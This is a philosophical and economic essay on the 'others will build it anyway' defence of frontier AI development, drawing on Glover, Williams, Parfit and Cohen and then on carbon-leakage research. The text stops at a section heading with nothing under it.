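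"Others will build it anyway" is a prediction about how much one company's choice matters. People also use it to justify what they are doing, and even if the prediction is accurate, it can be a bad justification, depending on who offers it.

### The scientist and his replacement

Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Polish translation, Glover 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Most of us wouldn't take the excuse seriously from a killer, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if we judge acts mainly by their consequences, as Glover does.

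Some people who say "it makes no difference" mean that the difference is small. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers again get no lunch, although no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts like mine together do a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

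Much of what a developer adds to a race is like the beans in Glover's example. It might release models slightly faster, hire a few more researchers, or raise money that its competitors then try to match. Glover treats elections differently, because a candidate either wins or loses and an extra vote usually changes nothing. Building the first system capable of causing a catastrophe may be more like winning an election. A developer could be right that somebody will build such a system whatever it does, and still be partly responsible for how soon that happens.

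People often answer the scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, but Glover doesn't think this helps. If we describe the scientist's act fully, including the fact that an equally qualified person would replace him, the question just becomes what will happen if he takes the job. If we leave out what other people will do, acting on the answer can be disastrous. A country in a military standoff might disarm because it would be best if every country did, and its enemies might then destroy it.

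Glover finds side effects a more promising consideration. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, while the other candidates may not care how useful their work is. His refusal may make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without being fired, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some side effects build on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these spirals and notes that it is very hard to predict where they will start or how fast they will grow.

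Glover accepts that side effects don't always defeat the excuse. It may be a good one for a scientist with no influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work. He says most people's refusals attract little attention, though one by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A frontier developer is more like Russell than an unknown scientist, so it has less reason to assume that nobody would notice if it stopped.

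### George and the zealous chemist

Bernard Williams had described a similar case in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health and small children. He can't find work, and the strain of his wife's job is harming the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research. The older man replies that the laboratory won't go away if George refuses, and that the job will go to someone likely to pursue the work with greater zeal. He admits he is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

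Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would say that George should obviously take the job. Many other people would doubt this answer. Williams suggests that they are relying on the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. A utilitarian does not accept this idea, and holds George responsible for a worse result if he knows his refusal will lead to it, even though another man brings it about.

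Glover worries that people who refuse on such grounds keep their own consciences clear at other people's expense. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull an old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and it breaks. A developer that paused only for the sake of its conscience, while expecting a reckless rival to take its place, might deserve the same criticism. Williams would reply that calling people squeamish doesn't show that they are wrong to refuse. If a company's staff are reluctant to build a dangerous system because they believe building it is wrong, the way to answer them is to discuss whether that belief is true.

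Williams also warns that people accept very weak evidence about the remote effects of an act when those effects support a respectable conclusion. They claim, for instance, that one lie will make the whole world less truthful. Supporters of a lone pause can make this mistake when they predict that the pause will change the industry's culture, and so can companies that expect to do good through their influence at the frontier.

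### At the same time, later, or by someone worse

The claim that others will build the system anyway does not specify when or how carefully they will build it, and the table shows how much depends on both.

| Forecast | Effect of stopping | What the forecast can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals build the same system at the same time | None on the system or its date | Not stopping for the sake of the outcome, but it gives no reason to continue |
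| Rivals build it later | The world gains time | Continuing, if the extra time is worth less than an earlier system |
| Someone less careful builds it | The system is more dangerous | Continuing, if that keeps the less careful builder from getting there first |

If rivals would build exactly the same system on the same date, the careful developer's marginal risk, meaning the risk its system adds to the risk from everyone else's, is zero, and so is its marginal benefit. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines someone who can save either J's life or K's arm, and who knows that somebody else will certainly save J if they don't. They should save K's arm, because J will live either way. A developer has to count its benefits in the same way, so it can't cite medical discoveries as a reason to carry on if its rivals would make the same discoveries on the same date.

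A developer can't argue that it must build advanced AI because its choice makes no difference. If that were true, nothing important would be lost when somebody else built the system. A developer that thinks it matters a great deal who builds the system is saying that its own choice makes a large difference, so it has to defend its conduct. A company can consistently say that it has no effect on whether the world gets advanced AI but a large effect on how safe that AI is. It then needs evidence that its own systems would be safer, and the fact that other companies are also building AI doesn't provide it.

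Developers are also rarely certain that their choice makes no difference. Parfit argues that we can usually ignore a very small chance of affecting a few people, but not a very small chance of affecting a great many. A nuclear engineer, for example, should take seriously a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If a developer is 95% sure that stopping would change nothing, it should base its decision on the other 5%, because in the 95% both choices lead to the same result. Stopping might do good or harm in the remaining cases, and the developer can't tell which from the fact that its choice probably doesn't matter.

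If others would build the system later, stopping gains time. Suppose a careful developer could build it now with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and an equally careful rival is six months behind. If each month of safety research reduces the risk by half a percentage point, and the rival uses the results, the risk falls to 7% when the careful developer stops. If the rival is less careful, so that its risk would be 15% now, the risk is still 12% six months later, and stopping has increased it. In general, stopping reduces the risk if the improvement over those months is greater than the initial difference in risk between the two developers. People would also wait longer for whatever benefits the system brings. The fact that others will build the system eventually therefore doesn't justify building it now, without some estimate of how long they would take and how careful they would be.

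The prediction that someone worse would build it gives the best reason to continue, but George's case is misleading here. The laboratory has one vacancy, so George keeps the zealous chemist out by taking it. In AI, the careful developer and its rivals can all build frontier models at once. It is as if the laboratory had hired both men and set them to compete. To use the older chemist's argument, a developer has to show that its work holds a worse one back, perhaps by winning customers, researchers or computer chips that would otherwise have gone to that company. (Mining companies have made a similar claim in court, saying that other mines would supply the coal if theirs didn't.)

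George would also do good mainly by working with less zeal. His reason for taking the job would justify doing enough weapons research to keep it, but not inventing a brilliant new weapon. Developers that want to influence the frontier usually think they have to keep up with it, so they can't work as slowly as George could.

### Harm that several developers do together

So far we have considered what one developer's choice changes, but Parfit thinks it is a mistake to consider only the effects of a single act. In one of his cases, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly, so Parfit says that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

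Parfit applies this idea to a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause severe pain. Under the principle Parfit uses to condemn them, each torturer acts wrongly partly because he believes enough of the others will press their buttons too. In cases like this, knowing that others will do the same is part of what makes the act wrong.

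Parfit says that the group that causes a harm is the smallest group such that, if all its members had acted differently, the harm wouldn't have happened. Suppose X and Y together kill someone. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire isn't part of the group that caused the death, because X and Y acting differently would have been enough to prevent it.

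Suppose that four developers each build a system that would cause a catastrophe by itself. All four would have had to stop to prevent it, so all four belong to the group and each acts wrongly, even though none could have prevented the catastrophe alone. If the careful developer's system is safe, it would have been enough for the other three to stop, so the careful developer, like Astaire, is outside the group and doesn't share the blame.

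Another of Parfit's cases gives the careful developer a better excuse. X tricks me into drinking a poison that will soon kill me painfully. Y can save your life by doing something that also kills me, immediately and painlessly. Y does it only because he knows that I am about to die. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly and that X alone has harmed me, since I would have lived if X had acted differently. A developer that builds a dangerous system only because its rivals are doing so, and would stop if they did, can compare itself to Y. The comparison holds only if the developer leaves people no worse off than its rivals would have and also does a lot of good.

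The argument that others will build it anyway also becomes less useful if every developer makes it. Suppose there are four developers, and each would have stopped if the other three had. Any three could then have prevented the catastrophe, so there is no single smallest group that could have done so. Parfit describes a similar case in which five people stand on a platform to save a hundred miners, although four would have been enough, and he still says that the five together save them. By the same reasoning, the four developers together cause the catastrophe, and none can exclude itself from that group by pointing to the other three. If there are only two developers and each would stop when the other did, either could have prevented the catastrophe alone, so "they will build it anyway" is false whichever of them says it.

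Even so, a developer can't decide whether to pause just by noticing that it belongs to a harmful group. In Parfit's example, if X refuses to shoot, Y still kills the victim. But Parfit adds that someone who has done the best he could alone may still have failed to do what he ought, if he could have persuaded his group to do something better. So a developer that concludes it should carry on for now also has to ask whether it could persuade the others to stop.

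A developer's duties may change once some of the others have stopped. Glover contrasts voting with pushing a car uphill. If I stop pushing, everyone else has to push harder, but if I don't vote, nobody else finds it harder to vote. He sees unfairness only in the case of the car. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, replies that not doing one's share may be unfair even when it burdens nobody. A developer that carries on while others pause seems to act unfairly on either view, since it can take their customers and make their restraint more expensive.

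### The kidnapper's argument

Glover ends his paper by mischievously concluding that even when "it makes no difference" is a good excuse, it may sometimes be better not to say so publicly. Most people tend to favor their own interests, and the results could be terrible if they all felt free to use the excuse. When one company uses it in public, every other company can use it too.

Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, considers what happens when people say such things out loud, using the example of a kidnapper. The argument is that children should be with their parents, and this kidnapper won't return a child unless its parents pay him, so they should pay. A friend of the family could sensibly offer this argument. If the kidnapper offers it, the premises are just as true, but he ought to be ashamed, because he is the one who makes the second premise true. The parents can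 ask him why he won't return their child for nothing, and he has no decent answer.

From this, Cohen develops his interpersonal test. An argument for a policy passes if it could justify the policy when any member of society presented it to any other. It fails if some speaker would be asked for a justification that they couldn't give and that someone else wouldn't be asked for.

Cohen's main target was a defense of the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. According to that defense, talented people work harder when taxes are lower, and the poor benefit. Cohen imagines rich people telling the poor, "If the tax goes back up, we will work less, and you will be worse off." A poor person could ask why the rich would work less, given that they would still be much better off than the poor. The rich can't reply that their high incomes are necessary to help the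 poor, because their own choice makes those incomes necessary. Cohen leaves aside the separate argument that the rich deserve the money.

An argument can fail the test and still support the right decision. The parents often should pay the kidnapper. Cohen notes that policies for punishing crime also fail, since criminals can't justify the crimes that make those policies necessary. When an argument fails, some of the people involved are treating others as forces to plan around rather than as people who owe one another reasons. This is compatible with Merely Circumstances, Enoch's thesis about other people's expected conduct, because the parents may treat the kidnapper's determination as a fact even though he can't do so himself.

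Speakers sometimes choose their words to hide their own part in what they predict. Cohen observed that British academics who wanted higher pay would warn that "academics will go abroad", when many meant that they themselves would go. "AI is coming" is vaguer still, because it leaves out the people who build it.

### Who is speaking to whom

The table applies Cohen's test to several versions of the claim.

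| Speaker and listener | What the speaker says | Who makes it true | What the listener can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer to the public | If we stop, our rivals will build it | Mainly the rivals | Would you stop if they did? |
| Careful developer to a rival | You will build it, so we have to | The rival | Have you offered to stop if we do? |
| Careful developer to its staff | If you won't build it, someone else here will | The developer | Why would you give them the work? |
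| Rival to the careful developer | We will build it whatever you do | The rival | What gives you the right? |
| All developers to the public | AI will be built anyway | The developers | Why don't you all stop? |

A careful developer can make this argument best to the public, because it can't simply decide what its rivals do. But it usually adds that it would build the system more safely, which it does control. The public can ask how the developer knows this and whether outsiders can check it.

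When a developer makes this argument to a rival, the rival can turn it around. Cohen gives a political example from the time of his lectures. Soviet generals could tell the leaders of Lithuania's independence movement to give up, because otherwise the army would intervene and there would be bloodshed. The Lithuanians could reply that the army should stay out to avoid bloodshed, because the movement would carry on regardless. Each side cites its own determination as a reason for the other to give way. Cohen says that if they thought they owed each other a justification, each would have to argue that what the other threatened to do was wrong. Two AI developers, or two countries, could have the same useless exchange for years.

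When an employee doesn't want to work on a dangerous model, a manager might answer that competitors will build it anyway, which is a claim about other people's choices. The manager might also answer that the company will replace the employee if they leave, but that is the company's own choice, and the manager can't defend the project by citing the company's determination to finish it.

Employees also have to justify their own part in the work. Cohen imagines a member of a large band of kidnappers who can truthfully say that changing his mind would make little or no difference. He still can't justify telling the child's parents that they must pay "us". An easily replaceable engineer may be less responsible for a dangerous model than someone who built it alone, but being replaceable doesn't make the work right.

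A rival that says it will carry on regardless is much like the kidnapper. It might protest that it isn't threatening anyone, only describing its plans. Cohen accepts that threats differ from warnings, but points out that a kidnapper who is fond of children, and would prefer to keep the child if nobody pays, is only giving a warning too. The rival might also be bluffing. Some of the rich people in Cohen's example would work just as hard after a tax increase, whatever they say beforehand. A careful developer should therefore find out whether its rivals mean what they say before treating their words as a reason to continue.

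Developers' public claim that others will build AI anyway is hardest to defend when we consider them as a group. Each can point to the others, but together they make the claim true. Amodei's claim that stopping is infeasible is therefore partly a prediction about what Anthropic will do. American and Chinese developers can likewise cite each other as a reason to continue.

AI developers have a better answer than the kidnappers, who could release the child whenever they liked. Even if four companies all want to stop, they may be unable to check on one another or may disagree about the terms. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to help solve this problem. A developer that supports a law binding every company is asking the public to help make "others will build it anyway" false. If it lobbies against such a law while repeating the phrase, it helps keep the claim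 true.

### "We did not start the race"

The careful developer will say that it has nothing in common with the kidnapper. It didn't start the race, its rivals would be building AI even if it had never existed, and it would stop if they stopped. It sees itself as more like the parents, who might use the same argument to ask a bank for a loan to pay the ransom. The parents can tell anyone that the child won't come home unless they pay, because they aren't holding the child.

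This is a good reply if it is true, but a company at the frontier also helps to drive the race. When it releases a stronger model, competitors feel they have to match it. It trains researchers who may later join other companies or start their own, and investors who see it raise billions may want to fund a competitor. Glover's principle of divisibility implies that it is responsible for a share of the speed even if no single release made a noticeable difference. Suppose rivals would have built a dangerous system in 2035 if the careful developer had never existed, but will now build one in 2030. The developer has to justify its part in those five years, even if it didn't cause the race.

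However, a developer can't undo the speedup it has already caused. If its rivals would now get there by 2030 without it, stopping today won't restore the five years. A developer that helped speed up the race may therefore face the same options as one that didn't, but its past still affects what it owes other people. It has more reason to pay for safety research and work for a joint pause, and the public has more reason to doubt its claim to be a bystander. If its next model would speed up its rivals again, it is still helping to make its own prediction come true.

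Developers sometimes add that anyone in their position would do the same. Cohen discusses the same reply from the rich to the poor. He says that a slave needn't be impressed if the master tells him, "You would have kept slaves too." The prediction may be correct, but it doesn't show that keeping slaves is justified. Cohen accepts that everyone may look after their own interests to some extent, but he doubts that this can justify extreme wealth alongside extreme poverty. The principle seems even less able to justify risking many people's lives.

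In another of Williams's cases, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to release nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills one himself. Williams doubts that it is obvious what Jim should do, even though the prisoners understand the offer and beg him to accept. By contrast, a developer that says others will build the system anyway usually hasn't asked the people it puts at risk whether they want it to continue. To ask them fairly, it would have to tell them how much sooner its work would make the system arrive, why it expects to be safer than its rivals, and what it has done to get everyone to stop.

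## Carbon leakage as a measured case of acting alone

Climate economists have been studying a version of the "others will do it anyway" argument since the early 1990s. When one country cuts its greenhouse gas emissions and others don't, emissions elsewhere may rise as a result, which economists call carbon leakage. Opponents of climate policy cite leakage much as AI companies cite their rivals, but the claim about leakage can be checked against decades of estimates.

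### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad that a country's cut causes, divided by the cut. Suppose a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 10 million tons a year. Emissions abroad rise by 30 million tons, but 28 million of that would have happened anyway. The tax caused the other 2 million, so the leakage rate is 2/10, or 20%, and the world emits 8 million tons less than it would have without the tax.

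At a rate of 100% the cut achieves nothing, and above 100% it raises the world's emissions. The climate version of the second-best argument's third premise, that acting alone makes things worse, therefore needs a rate above 100%. (A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, which makes this easier to calculate than the effect of a pause in AI development.)

Leakage can also make a cut too expensive even when the cut still lowers global emissions. If cutting a ton at home costs $50, each ton of global reduction costs $62.50 at 20% leakage ($50/0.8) and $500 at 90%. A government might reasonably refuse to pay that much, but it would be wrong to say that the cut would increase emissions.

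### How a cut at home changes emissions abroad

Many governments use emissions trading, in which they cap total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits within the cap. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews the evidence on leakage from these schemes and distinguishes several channels through which it occurs.

The most familiar channel of leakage is competitiveness. Permits make European steel more expensive, so customers buy more steel from countries without a carbon price, and over time companies may build their new plants there. In the energy channel, Europe burns less oil, so oil gets cheaper and people elsewhere burn more of it. Changes in income can also raise or lower emissions abroad. Leakage can happen within a country too, for instance when a scheme exempts small firms and business moves to them.

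A carbon price can also lower emissions abroad, because it encourages companies to develop cleaner methods that foreign companies may copy. If emissions abroad fall, the leakage rate is negative, and global emissions fall by more than the original cut.

Fullerton, Karney and Baylis (2011), in *Negative Leakage*, found another way that a carbon tax in one place can reduce emissions elsewhere. In their model, a government raises the carbon tax in one of two sectors (or countries). That sector's product becomes more expensive, so consumers buy more from the other sector, which raises its emissions. But companies in the taxed sector also replace carbon with clean inputs, such as the capital and labor needed to build wind turbines. This draws capital and labor away from the other sector, which reduces its output and emissions.

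Which effect is larger depends on two elasticities. Let σU measure how readily consumers switch between the two products, and σY how readily the taxed companies replace carbon with clean inputs. If each sector starts with half of the clean inputs, and carbon makes up half of the taxed sector's costs, a 10% rise in the tax changes the other sector's emissions by

2.5% × (σU − σY).

The other sector's emissions rise by 2.5% if σU is 1.5 and σY is 0.5, and fall by 2.5% if the two values are swapped. Electricity could be an example of the second case, since people keep using nearly as much when the price rises and power companies have other ways to generate it.

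This model leaves out the energy channel because it assumes that fuel costs the same however much people use. Winchester and Rausch (2013) include that channel in *A Numerical Investigation of the Potential for Negative Emissions Leakage*. At the opposite extreme, if the world's fuel supply is fixed, other regions burn whatever the taxed region doesn't, so negative leakage is impossible. They also simulated a tax of $30 a ton in the western United States. When capital and labor could move freely between regions, which the mechanism requires, leakage was positive under every combination of assumptions they tried. They put carbon's share of costs at about 2%, far below the half used in the example above. So the effect is probably real, but it seems more likely to reduce leakage a little than to reverse it.

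Baylis, Fullerton and Karney later used the same model in *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy* (2013) to show that negative leakage always comes with an economic loss, leaving aside the benefit to the climate, because people end up with less of both products. Positive leakage can come with an economic gain if the other sector already pays a higher carbon tax, since raising the lower tax reduces the distortion between the two sectors. This is a second-best result of the kind Lipsey and Lancaster described.

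### What the models predict

Most estimates of leakage rates come from computer models of the world economy. In a 2014 analysis of 310 estimates from 25 studies, Branger and Quirion found a typical range of 5% to 25% and an average of 14% when countries took no measures at the border. Chen and colleagues looked at simulations of emissions trading and found rates from −8% to 90%, with an average of 27%.

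*Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) reports leakage rates of up to 130% for climate policy in industrialized countries, the highest well-known figure. The result depends on three assumptions. Products such as steel are identical wherever they come from, so buyers switch supplier over a small difference in price. A factory's cost per unit falls as its output grows, so a plant that loses orders becomes less competitive. And a few large companies dominate each industry and respond strategically to one another. Under these conditions, a modest carbon price can push a whole industry abroad. If every ton of steel then came from a plant that emitted 30% more than the one it replaced, the leakage rate would be 130%.

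The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives Babiker's full range of leakage rates as 25% to 130%, depending on the assumptions, and cites other studies suggesting that real-world conditions make the highest rates unlikely. An earlier model of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had estimated leakage at only 10%. Babiker showed that cutting emissions alone could raise global emissions and identified the conditions under which it would, so researchers could check whether actual industries met them.

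Chen and colleagues also examined why the simulated leakage rates differ so much. One major factor is the share of the world's emissions that a policy covers. Each extra ten percentage points of coverage lowers the predicted leakage rate by nearly five points. In one model they cite, leakage through competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort. Adding one participant can therefore reduce leakage substantially if that participant would otherwise take the business.

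Surprisingly, a higher carbon price was not associated with more leakage. Estimates did depend on the type of model, but reviews disagree about the direction. Chen and colleagues found that models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 points lower than narrower models, whereas two earlier reviews had found that they gave higher rates. With differences this large, we can learn little from a single simulated rate unless we know the assumptions behind it.

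### What happened under emissions trading

Researchers can also compare companies or regions inside a trading scheme with similar ones outside it. Most have studied the EU's scheme, which began in 2005. Chen and colleagues pooled the three studies of international trade that met their standards and estimated an effect that was close to zero and not statistically significant. The exception, a study that used newer data on the carbon emitted in making imported goods, found a small amount of leakage from the EU.

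Four studies together show that investment clearly shifted away from places with emissions trading, especially in industries that can move easily. This happened in Europe and around China's pilot schemes, even though permits there averaged only about $5 a ton and the researchers followed companies for just four years. Some Chinese companies moved emissions to sister firms outside the pilots, but multinationals in the EU apparently did not. In Tokyo and neighboring Saitama, companies cut emissions even at sites that the local schemes didn't cover.

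Leakage in the US electricity sector comes closest to what the models predict. California and a group of northeastern states put a price on carbon from power plants, but neighbors already connected to them by power lines did not. Plants outside the northeastern scheme generated more electricity, mostly by burning natural gas. One simulation put California's leakage rate at 45%. Another study found 42% in the electricity sector, but noted that the US was also exporting more of the coal it no longer burned and that gas production was rising worldwide. Counting those effects might push the total above 100%, so a leakage estimate can be low simply because it leaves out effects abroad.

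Simulated rates are usually higher than observed ones for several reasons. The EU gave vulnerable industries most of their permits free during the years that researchers have studied most, so those companies had less reason to leave. Energy was a small part of many companies' costs, and some could pass the price of permits on to their customers. The trade studies therefore show that a lenient policy with safeguards caused little leakage, but they can't show how much a strict one would have caused.

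The two methods also measure different things. A simulation can include every channel, but a comparison between companies can't detect a fall in the world oil price, because it affects all of them. Investment is slow, so a study of trade over a few years may miss factories that open abroad later. Many models also miss them because they assume that capital can't move. In real data, the policy's effect is hard to isolate because recessions and changes in energy prices happen at the same time.

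The evidence suggests that a cut in one country's demand for fossil fuels usually reduces the world's emissions, though by less than the cut. In the cases with high estimated leakage rates, such as electricity, buyers can easily switch to a nearly identical product from a supplier that doesn't pay for its carbon.

### When acting alone weakens a later bargain

These channels all work through markets, but governments may also respond directly to one another. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) analyzes a country that cuts its emissions further than its own interest requires, perhaps to set a good example. In the model, which *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) restates, each country benefits from everyone's cuts but pays only for its own. The more others cut, the less a further cut is worth, so when one country cuts more, the rest cut less.

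Suppose two countries, A and B, cut emissions by q units in total. Each gets a benefit of 12q − q²/2 and pays half the square of its own cut.

| | A's cut | B's cut | Total cut | A's net benefit | B's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own interest | 4 | 4 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| A commits itself to 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 49.5 | 63 |
| Equal agreement | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |

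When A cuts two more units, B responds by cutting one fewer, so total cuts rise by only one. In this model B never offsets all of A's extra cuts, so acting alone still helps a little.

Negotiation can reverse that. If A hadn't acted, B would have gained 1.6 from the equal agreement, so it would have had a reason to sign. Once A has committed to cutting 6 units whatever happens, B can get 63 by doing nothing more, and the equal agreement would leave it 5.4 worse off. A can now get an agreement only by taking on a larger share of the cuts. Hoel found that total emissions could even be higher than if A had acted selfishly, and he doubted that environmental groups were wise to press their governments for unilateral cuts.

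A loses its bargaining power in this example because its extra cut is unconditional. If A could credibly threaten to go back to 4 units unless B agreed to do more, B would still have something to gain by signing.

Hoel also assumed that B learns nothing from what A does. Brandt considers a country that has privately found out that cutting emissions is cheap. Saying so won't convince other countries, since every country wants its neighbors to believe this and cut more. But a large, costly cut may convince them, and if their own costs are likely to be similar, they will cut more too. Ten years later, *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup, 2013) showed that an early cut can also prove that a country is seriously worried about pollution damage. If other countries respond to that in the negotiations, total emissions fall.

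These are possibility results, and they depend on others being uncertain about something that the cut would reveal. Brandt warns that the country most likely to act alone is the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it has probably overestimated that response. Bidders at an auction face the same problem, since the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize's value.

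### Leaving oil in the ground

Most climate policies reduce demand for fossil fuels. A country that produces them can also cut supply, which is closer to what an AI developer does when it decides not to build a system. Leakage then occurs because the price of oil rises, which encourages other producers to pump more.

Norway is the most closely studied example. It produces about 2% of the world's oil, and burning what it extracts releases roughly ten times as much carbon dioxide as the country emits. Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, estimated what would happen if Norway produced less oil. For every ton of carbon dioxide avoided by leaving oil in the ground, extra oil from other producers would add 0.55 tons, a switch to coal and gas would add 0.09, and differences in emissions from extraction would add about 0.01, so global emissions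 would fall by 0.35 tons.

Cutting Norwegian oil consumption saves more, a net 0.68 tons for every ton cut. Fæhn and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Norway should make about two thirds of its contribution by producing less oil. Its aging fields earn little profit on each barrel, so closing them early is cheap, while further cuts in consumption are expensive. For a target of 5 million tons, relying on consumption alone would more than double the cost. *Supply side climate policy in Norway* (Holtsmark, 2018) reviewed the wider literature and also found that the best mix of policies would include less extraction. A high leakage rate counts against a cut in production, but doesn't rule it out if the cut is cheap enough.

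The oil industry reached a very different conclusion. Rystad Energy's *Utslippseffekten av produksjonskutt på norsk sokkel* (2021), a report that the Norwegian oil and gas association commissioned, estimated that other producers would replace 91% of any oil that Norway cut. The method is simple. If a 1% rise in price lowers demand by D% and raises other producers' output by S%, they replace a share of the missing oil equal to

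S/(S + D).

The table compares the two studies using this formula. It leaves out OPEC's strategic behavior, so the first figure is slightly lower than 55%.

| Assumptions | D | S | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fæhn and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Rystad Energy | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |
| Demand from Fæhn and colleagues, supply from Rystad Energy | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| Demand from Rystad Energy, supply from Fæhn and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.5 | 83% |

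Much of the disagreement is about how much people cut their oil use when the price rises, and both studies base their figure on published research. Rystad Energy assumes that Norway announces the cut at least ten years ahead, which gives other producers time to replace the lost oil. But drivers would also have time to buy electric cars, so 0.1 seems low for the response of demand over ten years. The report also leaves out any effect of Norway's example on other countries.

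If higher prices reduce consumption at all, other producers will replace less than 100% of a cut in oil production. The cut can therefore raise emissions only if the replacement is dirtier, counting both the new oil and whatever people use instead of oil. Burning a barrel releases about 362 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If producers elsewhere replace 91% of the oil, emissions from burning oil fall by 33 kilograms for each barrel that Norway cuts. That reduction would be cancelled out if extracting and refining the replacement oil emitted roughly 40 kilograms more per barrel. If they replace only half, the difference would have to be more than 350 kilograms. Anyone who argues that a worse producer will step in therefore needs to estimate both how much that producer would supply and how much worse it is.

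Rystad Energy found that cutting Norwegian oil production would lower global emissions slightly, by 8 kilograms a barrel, even with 91% of the oil replaced. Its headline claim that production cuts would raise emissions depends on gas. It assumed that the replacement gas would be half Russian pipeline gas and half American liquefied gas, both of which cause more emissions than Norwegian gas before they are burned. An equal cut in oil and gas would then raise global emissions by 9 kilograms for each barrel's worth of energy. That rise becomes a fall if D for oil is 0.2 instead of 0.1. A year after the report came out, Russia stopped most of its pipeline deliveries to Europe, so the assumption about replacement gas was soon out of date.

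Later studies for the industry reach similar conclusions. Wood Mackenzie's *The Norwegian emissions dilemma* estimates that approving no new Norwegian fields would add 230 million tons of emissions between 2024 and 2040. The producer Aker BP commissioned the work after Norwegian courts had invalidated permits for three developments. Industry funding doesn't make the figure wrong, and Norwegian oil and gas is cleaner to extract than most. But companies that wanted to keep producing paid for these studies, while Fæhn and colleagues worked at Norway's statistics agency and a university, which is a good reason to examine the elasticities closely.

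The effect of acting alone can depend as much on other countries' commitments as on their markets. The EU caps total emissions from its power stations and heavy industry, so if a Norwegian factory in the scheme makes an extra cut, it may free up permits for a factory elsewhere in Europe. Faehn (2018) made a similar point about oil in a lecture on whether Norway should still cut production after the Paris Agreement. If the agreement succeeded in imposing a binding cap on global emissions, leaving Norwegian oil in the ground would let people emit more from other sources. If it failed, the cut would still do some good. On this view, cutting production is a kind of insurance, and expecting others not to comply is a reason to act alone.

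### Charging for carbon at the border

A country that fears leakage may be able to address its cause rather than accept the leakage or abandon the cut. The economist Bård Harstad has suggested that countries buy foreign deposits that are barely worth extracting and leave them in the ground. Producers abroad would then have nothing to bring into use when the price rose, though Fæhn and colleagues note that such deals would be hard to negotiate.

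The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the emissions from producing the goods they bring in, at a rate linked to the price of EU carbon permits. It covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. It came fully into force in January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions. Importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027, so it is too early to measure the full charge's effects.

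Suppose, for example, that a European mill and a foreign one can each make a ton of steel for €600 and emit two tons of carbon dioxide. At a permit price of €80 a ton, the European steel costs €760. The foreign steel costs €650 after shipping, so it wins the order. A full border charge adds €160, raising the foreign price to €810, and the European mill keeps its customer. But a cleaner foreign mill that emitted only one ton would pay €80 and could undercut the European mill at €730. A foreign government could also tax the carbon and keep money that would otherwise go to the EU, because importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad.

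In Lipsey and Lancaster's terms, the missing carbon price abroad is the unmet condition, and the border charge partly corrects for it on goods sold in Europe. The charge doesn't help European companies that export, since their competitors in other markets still pay nothing for carbon. It also doesn't stop people elsewhere from burning the fuel that Europe leaves unused. In the simulations that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lowered the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points but didn't eliminate leakage.

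Until now the EU has relied mainly on free permits, which it plans to withdraw by 2034 from industries covered by the border charge. *The Economics of Carbon Leakage Mitigation Policies* (Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli, 2024) compares the two approaches in a model of trade. Free permits protect companies both at home and in export markets, and companies keep the same incentive to reduce emissions, but more of the dirtier producers enter the market. A border charge avoids that problem but protects companies only at home.

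The charge also puts pressure on other governments. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared the results of several economic models and found that border charges do little to reduce the overall cost of cutting emissions, and mainly shift it onto the countries that aren't cutting theirs. That may persuade some of those countries to join in, but others could see it as coercion and start a trade war.

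## What a lone pause does to AI development

An AI developer that pauses alone can leave the world less safe if its rivals' systems are more dangerous than its own, even if those rivals replace only part of what it gives up. This differs from carbon emissions, where a country that makes cuts alone usually lowers the world's total because other countries rarely make up the whole cut.

### Two ways a pause can backfire

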